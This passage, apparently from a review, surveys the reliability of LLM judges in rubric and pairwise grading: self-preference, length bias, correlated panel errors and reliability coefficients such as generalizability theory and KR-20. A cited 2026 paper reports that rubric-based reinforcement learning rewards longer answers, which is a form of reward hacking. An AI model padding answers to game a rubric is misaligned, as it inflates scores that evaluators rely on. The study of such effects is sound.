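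The 95.6% slightly overstates the judges' agreement. Lin calculated it from averages of three gradings, which removes much of each judge's random variation. It also pools 144 answers to 24 questions, so it partly reflects differences between easy and hard questions, on which most competent judges would agree. For a single grading, the intraclass correlation was 0.922, which is still high.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six cheap judges grade the answers again.

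| What the judge saw besides the question | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | |
| Official answer, no criteria | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria did not measurably change reliability, but removing the official answer as well made the judges give higher scores and agree less with each other. They could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve without it. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been.

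This comparison is limited to twelve questions, of which only five clearly separated the six sets of answers and three had no official answer to remove. Criteria may still matter in HealthBench, where the judge sees no reference answer and the criteria contain the expected content. Removing them would be more like removing Lin's official answers.

No human graded any of the answers. To check whether the scores were correct, Lin had the judges grade two extra answer sheets. The blank one scored zero every time, and the one with the official answers copied in averaged 0.99. The judges can evidently score blank and perfect answers accurately, but we don't know whether they would give a half-right answer the same mark as an examiner would.

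### Choosing between two answers

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared LLM judges with human labels on four datasets. On three of them, the judge picks the better of two answers, and on the fourth it gives a grade on a three-level scale. The judges were four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, four successive releases of MiniMax M2, and two models from other companies.

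GLM-5.1 was the most accurate judge on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, with 90.0% correct, and it also did best on the three-level grades. MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM, another set of pairs, with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro led on a third set with 74.2%. Larger judges weren't always more accurate. The largest Qwen3 scored 67.8% on LLMBar, compared with 46.3% for the smallest, but on PandaLM it scored slightly lower than the smallest, 76.9% compared with 77.9%.

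Swapping the order of the two answers in LLMBar changed MiniMax-M2.7's choice in 14.7% of cases and the smallest Qwen3 model's choice in 32.0%.

One of their results is closer to Lin's. On the pairwise datasets, consecutive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Replacing a judge with one of similar strength therefore had little effect on average accuracy, although two judges with equal accuracy can still make different errors.

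### Why the results differ

The order effect can't arise in the same form in rubric grading, because the judge sees only one answer at a time. A pairwise judge also has to choose its own criteria, which may differ from pair to pair. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1%.

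Lin's judges usually had an official answer, while the pairwise judges mostly had to work out for themselves which answer was right. In Lin's experiment, reliability fell sharply without the official answer.

Judges are also less consistent when the answers are closer in quality. Feng and colleagues built an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, in which one model wrote all six answers. When the two answers in a pair swapped places, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent results for 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5 Chat did so for 14.3% and 43.6%. The human rates were 14.5% and 33.2%, but different people judged each order, so these figures include disagreements between people. A comparison between a model and its fine-tuned version may well be closer to the hard set.

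The judges also differed in strength. Lin's cheap judges were recent commercial models, whereas the smallest Qwen3 did worse than chance on LLMBar. Lin did not test how weak a judge can be before the scores start to change.

### Judges tested one criterion at a time

RuVerBench is a better guide to HealthBench-style grading than either study, because the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion. The benchmark, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), contains 2,458 criteria paired with the output of AI agents. Human annotators labelled each criterion as met or unmet. Of these criteria, 1,615 concern research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and 843 concern coding-agent logs averaging about 49,400 tokens.

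Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives met and unmet criteria equal importance. It depends on two error rates. The false-accept rate is the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks as met, and the false-reject rate is the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false-accept rate} + \text{false-reject rate}}{2}$$

Guessing gives 50%. The table shows five of the 18 judges, plus the human annotators' average score against the final labels.

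| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges are about as accurate as the annotators. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, is nearly as accurate as the best judges on reports but much less accurate on the longer coding logs. Strong judges also perform differently depending on the type of criterion. On criteria about the logic of a research report, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 86.4%, a gap that would matter when using the scores to study reasoning.

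A judge may be strict on one kind of material and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when it graded coding logs but accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on the logs and strict on the reports. In a test on a fifth of the data, telling the judge to require that each criterion be explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. All these figures may be somewhat optimistic for ordinary rubrics, because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence.

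*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM judges in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Thirty-eight professionals wrote the tasks and criteria, then marked whether answers by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 met each criterion, which gave 7,347 expert labels. The researchers tested the judges on half of these labels.

They also defined a bias index to find judges that treat the three models unequally. For each model $m$, let $b_m$ be the share of criteria that the judge marks as met minus the share that the experts mark as met. The index is

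$$B = \max_m b_m - \min_m b_m$$

GPT-4.1 scored all three models too high, by 5.5 points for o3, 4.6 for R1 and 5.0 for Grok 4. Its bias index, the difference between the largest and smallest excess, is therefore only 0.9 (5.5 − 4.6). A constant excess, like that from a uniformly lenient rubric, largely cancels in a before-and-after comparison, but an uneven one does not.

| Judge | Physics (macro-F1) | Chemistry (macro-F1) | Finance (macro-F1) | Consulting (macro-F1) | Bias index |
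|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.8 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 13.8 |

Wang and colleagues chose the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the benchmark's judge, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style criteria and low effort for the rest. This combination had a macro-F1 of 78.7 and a bias index of 0.5. They picked it using the same labels they report results on, so it might do slightly worse on new tasks.

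### Preference for a judge's own family

The bias index doesn't show whether a judge favours its own maker. GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, was harshest on OpenAI's o3. Three of the judges, o3, Grok 4 and R1, had also written the answers being scored, and only o3 was most generous to its own. Grok 4 was more generous to R1 than to itself, and R1 was slightly less harsh on Grok 4 than on itself.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found self-preference in every judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst without knowing which model wrote which. The study measured self-preference by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the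 other seven judges gave that answer.

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was about the same, at 1.26, when the judges ranked 100 of the question sets without any criteria. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so they were not simply reacting to the model names.

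A judge may prefer its own answers because they are actually better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection to simple measures of self-preference and proposes comparing the judge's scores with trusted ones. Ansari and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that got a question wrong may also be unsure how to judge the answers, and so may choose its own wrong answer by chance. The paper tests for this by replacing that answer with another model's wrong answer and checking whether the judge chooses the replacement just as often.

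Random errors could explain some of the apparent self-preference in the medical results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put each one in position 4.5 on average. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers had an average rank of 6.99, so random errors in Qwen's own judging would move them up and look like self-preference. Claude Opus 5's answers had an average rank of 1.89, so random errors would move them down, yet Opus placed them almost a full position higher than the other judges did. Random errors can't explain that result or the large effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers ranked near the middle.

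A more serious limit is that physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that favors one treatment will probably recommend it and give high scores to answers that do the same. If that treatment is the right one, the model's ranking may be more accurate than the other judges'.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures self-preference using criteria that a program can check. It divides a judge's false-accept rate on its own output by its rate on output from unrelated models. When GPT-5 judged whether code passed given tests, the ratio was 20. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of outputs matched for how hard they were to judge. However, GPT-5 was right on 97% of these verdicts, so the ratio compares two small error rates.

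On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Only six of the 12 judges had a self-preference ratio clearly above 1, and the two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly. The study's reference labels came from a majority vote of five models, not from physicians. The study also found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading.

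Lin found no self-preference. Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. This is weak evidence that the bias is absent in general, because it covers only one model from each family. The result fits the idea that self-preference is strongest when a judge must rely on its own view of what is correct, as with the medical rankings or code it cannot run, and weaker when there is an official answer.

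### Preference for longer answers

In the medical study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 positions higher. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so this alone isn't evidence of bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Three of its five judges favored the padded versions. Claude slightly disfavored them, yet it chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time. In Yang, Hou and Yang's padding test, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

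Lin found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a rank correlation between length and score that was typically 0.60 to 0.74. Lin attributes this to longer answers covering more of the rubric's criteria, rather than to the judges preferring length itself. In support of this, Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but scored almost the same on average, 0.875 against 0.868. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't confirm it, since Sonnet's answers could have been a little worse and gained from their length.

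Human raters also reward length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's scores on one set of essays correlated less strongly with length than human raters' scores did. On another set, a model judge was somewhat more sensitive to length than the human raters.

A rubric can favour long answers even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that longer answers meet more of the criteria that require certain content to be present, while length has almost no relation to whether answers meet criteria that require something to be absent. The effect in ProfBench was modest. A setting that made GPT-5's answers 31% shorter lowered its score by 3.0 points, and one that made them 32% longer raised it by 1.1.

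Some benchmarks now correct for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates how scores change when models write more or less verbosely, then lowers the scores of answers longer than a reference length (1,151 characters for its standardised clinical cases) and raises those of shorter ones. The correction discourages padding but may also penalise answers that need the extra length to explain their reasoning.

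### Missing domain knowledge

A judge without a reference answer may lack the knowledge to recognise a correct answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) describes a judge that rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. A gap in knowledge this small barely affects overall accuracy, so a developer might not notice it.

In ProfBench, GPT-5 at high effort scored 9 points higher than GPT-4.1 as a judge in physics but no higher in chemistry, where even the best judges scored only about 70. This may reflect a wider gap in the judges' knowledge, since more reasoning helps with calculations but can't supply missing facts. Disagreement among experts is unlikely to fully explain the chemistry results, because agreement was very high when other specialists relabelled part of the data. Missing context may also have contributed, since the judges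 saw the answer and the criterion but not the original task.

When an official answer exists, it can replace much of this knowledge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors graded answers about legislation using the official answers and relevant legal texts. The task did not require legal expertise, and their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A model judge agreed with the human grades in 88.3% of cases. It accepted only 3% of the answers the humans rejected but rejected 15% of those they accepted, often because a correct answer was less specific than the judge required.

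Graders who know the law can still disagree about how many marks to deduct for a mistake. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5. The models' explanations mention the missing provision, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their scores. Their close agreement would count as high reliability, even though the examiners disagreed widely. This is only one answer, but it shows why agreement between models can't replace a check against experts.

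### Why panels help less than expected

Taking a majority vote, either among several judges or among repeated runs of one, improves on a single unreliable judgment much less than it would if errors were independent, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. If each vote were right 75% of the time and errors were independent, three votes would give the right result 84.4% of the time and five votes 89.6%.

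Yang, Hou and Yang model this by letting the chance of a correct vote differ between items. Let $p$ be the judge's average accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between errors in different votes on the same item. For each item, the chance $q$ that any one vote is correct comes from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

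When $\rho$ is close to 0, every item has nearly the same chance of a correct vote, and voting helps about as much as the independent model predicts. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets most items either right almost every time or wrong almost every time, and more votes change little. The table applies the model to a judge with $p$ = 0.75.

| Votes | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if $\rho$ = 0.7 |
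|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 75.6% |

Yang, Hou and Yang measured correlations between repeated votes by the same judge on LLMBar of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its votes were independent, majority voting would have lowered its accuracy, because it was right less than half the time. Predictions from the correlation model were typically within 1 percentage point of the observed accuracy, compared with errors of 8 to 9 points when assuming independence. Some of this good fit is expected because $\rho$ was estimated from the same votes.

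Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with labels based on 100 human annotators per item. The formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many similar judges a researcher adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

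The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a researcher needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Models from different families shared almost as much error as models from the same family (0.389 against about 0.436), and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

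Kohli tested classification and pairwise choices but not rubric grading, where judges' errors may be less similar. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports. If this figure is the number of errors two judges have in common divided by the number made by either, independent errors would overlap by about 4%. By a rough calculation, the correlation between judges' errors would then be about 0.2, and the three judges would be worth about 2.1 independent votes, compared with 1.7 using Kohli's correlation.

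Repeated voting improved accuracy in RuVerBench, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Lin found no average gain in reliability from panels of more than two judges, but larger panels reduced the risk of choosing an unusually poor combination of judges.

Panels are more useful against self-preference. If one of five judges gives its own model 4.6 extra points and the other four are neutral, the model's average score rises by about 0.9 points. Leaving that judge out removes its bonus entirely, but any preference the other four share for the same style remains.

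## What reliability coefficients say about a judge

An evaluator who wants steadier scores can add questions, add judges or run the same judge again. The best option depends on where the variation in the scores comes from, and most reliability coefficients measure only part of that variation.

### Five sources of variation

A rubric score could change for at least five reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. The same judge might give different verdicts if it ran again. A different judge or a reworded grading prompt might also change the verdicts. The rubric's author could have chosen other criteria, and the test could have contained other questions.

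*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured several reliability coefficients together. Twelve LLM judges each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on the 0–1,000 scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 16.7% |
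| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Judges disagree about particular topics | 1.0% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

Some reliability studies measure only the variation between repeated runs, which is the last row of the table. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had each judge pick the best of five answers 100 times, changing only the random seed. They summarised each judge's consistency with McDonald's omega, which estimates the share of variation in repeated measurements that comes from one common value. In Sunkavalli's data, a judge can do well on this kind of test and still disagree with other judges, because repeated runs add so little to the variation in scores. Nine of the twelve judges reached a repeatability of 0.80 with a single run.

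Much of the run-to-run variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the judge. An evaluator can therefore make some judges almost perfectly repeatable by changing one setting, without making them any better at grading.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits the variance of scores among sources like these and uses the result to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. Educational researchers developed it for human examiners. The evaluator first decides what the scores should distinguish, for example answers. Several judges then grade every answer several times under several wordings of the prompt, and the evaluator estimates a variance for each source. The predicted reliability is

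$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{aw}}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{aj}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{awj}}{n_w n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_w n_j n_r}}$$

where $n_w$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wordings, judges and runs. The variance between answers is $\sigma^2_a$. The terms $\sigma^2_{aw}$ and $\sigma^2_{aj}$ measure how far different wordings and different judges reorder the answers, $\sigma^2_{awj}$ does the same for particular combinations of the two, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variation between runs.

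Like the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, $G$ suits rankings. If the level of the score matters, the denominator must also include the variance from differences in overall strictness between judges and between wordings. The resulting coefficient is called the dependability coefficient.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example in which three judges grade 120 short texts by language learners, under four prompt wordings and with five runs each. The data are simulated, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates for real judges. The variance between texts is 1.089, and the error variances are 0.052 for wordings, 0.154 for judges, 0.072 for combinations of wording and judge, and 0.108 for runs. For one judge, one wording and one run, $G$ is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74.

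Yet repeated runs of a single judge under a single wording agreed with each other at about 0.93. When only the runs vary, a judge's consistent tendency to score particular answers high or low is counted as a real difference between the answers. Moving those three terms from the error to the signal gives 1.367/1.475, or about 0.93.

| Wordings | Judges | Runs | Gradings per answer | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
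| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Here five runs of one judge cost more than two judges with two wordings each, and they improve reliability much less.

### Adding questions, judges or runs

A benchmark has to distinguish models, not single answers, so questions become another source of error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses this version of the formula:

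$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

Here $m$ stands for models and $n_i$ is the number of questions. The term $\sigma^2_{mj}$ is the variance from judges favouring particular models across all questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce it, so with a single judge $G$ cannot exceed $\sigma^2_m/(\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mj})$.

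Anand estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments, in which nine judges gave answers an overall grade from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of general open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.798 for the six current judges and 0.60 for the full panel, which included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. A single current judge therefore can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench no matter how many questions are used, but five judges can reach it with 30. On the other three question sets, the ceiling for the current judges was between 0.83 and 0.93.

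Better grading instructions helped more than a larger panel. MT-Bench has its own grading prompt, with a ten-point scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Using it instead of Anand's general rubric cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. This fits Lin's finding that judges agree much better when they can see an official answer, but Anand also changed the prompt and the scale, so the reference answers may not explain the whole improvement.

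By this formula, HealthBench, with its 5,000 conversations and one standard judge, must already be close to its ceiling, so another 5,000 conversations would barely raise its reliability. Estimating that ceiling requires having several judges grade several models.

Anand also calculated how best to allocate a fixed number of grading requests on MT-Bench across questions, judges and runs. A single run was best for every total. With 120 requests, the best design used 30 questions and four judges, and with 1,080 it used 108 questions and ten judges.

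Whether judges or questions contribute more of the variance in a score depends on the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score on a safety benchmark, while repeated runs made up less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, so the evaluator should add questions first.

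### A coefficient that can't see the judge

All of these calculations need several judges or several wordings. Some older statistics are tempting because they need only one set of verdicts from one judge and no expert labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested what these statistics show about the judge.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own checklist of ten criteria. Every answer contained a random selection of prepared sentences, one for each criterion it met, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. A similar sentence that made a different claim usually replaced each missing one. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

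The main statistic was KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures whether the criteria in a checklist tend to be met by the same answers:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of criteria, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. In the correct verdicts, answers met each criterion about 55% of the time, so the sum of $p_j(1 - p_j)$ over the 10 criteria is about 2.47. The total scores had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

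KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same coefficient, so Haiku's low figure does not show that it was an unreliable judge.

The two figures match so closely partly by luck. Random errors at Haiku's error rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the data, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to +0.074.

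When one judge under one prompt gives one verdict for each answer and criterion, the verdicts can be analysed only for variation between answers, variation between criteria, and a residual. If the judge is too generous to a confident-sounding answer on every criterion, that answer looks better than it is. If it is too generous on one criterion for every answer, that criterion looks easier than it is. The judge's other errors are mixed into the residual with real differences in which answers meet which criteria. To separate the judge's errors from real differences, a researcher has to vary the judge or the prompt, or know the correct verdicts.

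Running a judge twice under the same prompt isn't enough to assess it, because identical scores produce a reliability coefficient of 1.000 however bad they are. Zhu's judge gave identical scores on both runs in a small pilot. Zhu proposes rewording the grading instruction instead, but simulations showed that three wordings give only a rough estimate of reliability.

Zhu then simulated a judge with the same 4.72% error rate and changed only how much the answers differed. When every answer had the same 50% chance of meeting each criterion, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the chances ranged from 10% for the weakest answers to 90% for the strongest, it averaged 0.68. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time had nearly the same KR-20 (0.457) as one that was wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set of answers (0.451).

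Two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions had similar problems. With a pass mark of five criteria, Haiku made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.600 for Haiku and 0.543 for the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812 for Haiku and 0.781 for the correct verdicts. Perfect grading therefore scored slightly lower than Haiku's on both. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is useful for estimating how much a pass depends on which ten criteria were in the checklist, but it doesn't measure how well the judge grades.

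The study used one judge, which mostly had to recognise sentences, so its 4.72% error rate is probably lower than it would be on a realistic rubric. The argument about what a single judge's verdicts can reveal applies to any model.

### When the answers are more alike

Psychometricians call the effect in Zhu's simulation "restriction of range." It affects every coefficient that divides the variance between answers by the total variance, including those from studies with many judges.

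In Lin's exam-grading study, the variance shares are 95.6 for the answers, 0.2 for the judges' overall strictness and 4.3 for disagreements about particular answers. Reliability is 95.6/(95.6 + 0.2 + 4.3), or about 0.96. If the same judges graded answers that were five times closer together in quality, the standard deviation between answers would fall by a factor of 5 and the variance by a factor of 25, from 95.6 to 3.8. Reliability would then be 3.8/(3.8 + 0.2 + 4.3), or about 0.46, even though the judges made the same errors as before.

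If reliability is $R$ and the answers move $k$ times closer together, the new reliability is

$$R' = \frac{R}{R + k^2(1-R)}$$

Lin reports a real case like this. On six questions with no published marking criteria, mostly essays, the scores of the six sets of answers were about five times closer together than on the other questions. The judges disagreed about as much as on questions with detailed criteria, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.466. Without human graders, we can't tell whether the answers really were that similar in quality or the judges failed to detect the differences.

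Restriction of range also affects results that make judges look unreliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times and attributes 44.7% of the variance to random differences between runs. This noise had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. These figures give a standard deviation between questions of only about 0.67 points. If the spread between questions had been twice as large, the same noise would have made up about 17% of the variance.

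### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

A model and its fine-tuned version are often much closer in quality than the models in a typical reliability study. A judge with a reliability of 0.96 across a varied set of answers may therefore be unable to tell which version is better. Conversely, a low coefficient on the two versions' answers doesn't mean the judge has become less accurate.

In Anand's data, on questions chosen because they separate models well, differences between models made up 16.6% of the variance across the full range of models but only 1.9% across ten current frontier models. A single judge would put two neighbouring models from the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

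It is more useful to report the error in points. Anand's minimum detectable difference is

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

where $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the error variance defined above. The variance between models doesn't appear in it, so the result doesn't depend directly on how varied the models are. With 30 questions and one judge from the full panel, it was 0.58 to 1.24 points on the scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons, converted to the same scale, was 0.28 points.

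These thresholds may be too strict for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because the formula treats the two as unrelated. If a judge overrates the original model because of its style, it will probably overrate the fine-tuned version too. This bias largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, unless fine-tuning changed the style. A direct check is to have several judges grade both versions and see how much the measured gain varies between judges.

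### The item-response approach

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the grading prompt, which Zhu's single-prompt statistics don't. They give each judge the original prompt and three versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fit a graded response model, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. Here each answer has a hidden quality $\theta$, and the probability that it receives a score of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

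$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, so a wording that makes the judge stricter raises the thresholds. The slope $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes answers on either side of a threshold. An answer's quality $\theta$ is the same for all four prompts, which separates the effect of the wording from the quality of the answers. Each score above the lowest has its own threshold, so the step from 2 to 3 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

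For each judge, Choi and colleagues calculate how much the results shift between prompts, and also a marginal reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \overline{\sigma^2}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated qualities, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average uncertainty of those estimates. A high reliability coefficient doesn't rule out sensitivity to the prompt. Judges of computer-generated images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 but were very sensitive to small changes in wording.

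Choi and colleagues treat a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and interpret a low one as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the graded answers differ. Varying the prompt shows how much the prompt affects the scores, but restriction of range can still lower any coefficient that includes the variance between answers.

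The study's results support the objection. All seven judges had reliability coefficients between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chatbot replies were understandable, and between 0.83 and 0.93 when rating the relevance of summaries. It is hard to believe that all seven can judge relevance but not understandability. Most of the replies may have been understandable, and the yes-or-no scale left little room to separate them. The scale also affected GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of replies, which rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when a five-point scale replaced a three-point one. A fixed threshold between those values would reject GPT-4o on the three-point scale and accept it on the five-point one.

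### Why a constant bias never shows up

Reliability coefficients compare variances, and adding the same amount to every score leaves every variance unchanged, so the coefficients can't detect a judge that scores everything too high or too low by a constant amount. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

Comparing judges reveals only the differences between their biases. Sunkavalli's twelve judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. The dependability coefficient would reflect that gap, but not any leniency that all twelve shared. Averaging more runs wouldn't reveal shared leniency either, because it reduces random error without removing bias.

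A constant bias cancels out in a before-and-after comparison if the same judge scores both tests. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the essays scores that were on average 133 points lower than those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between the two tests could mistake the new judge's lower scores for a decline in the model being tested.

Some biases raise the coefficient. Kishore's simulated judges all gave extra credit for length, about 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length, and the calculation counted this as a real difference between answers. The variance between answers was 1.089 for the judges and 0.871 for the human raters. The bias wasn't visible in the correlation between judge and human scores, which was 0.88. It appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between those scores grew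 with length.

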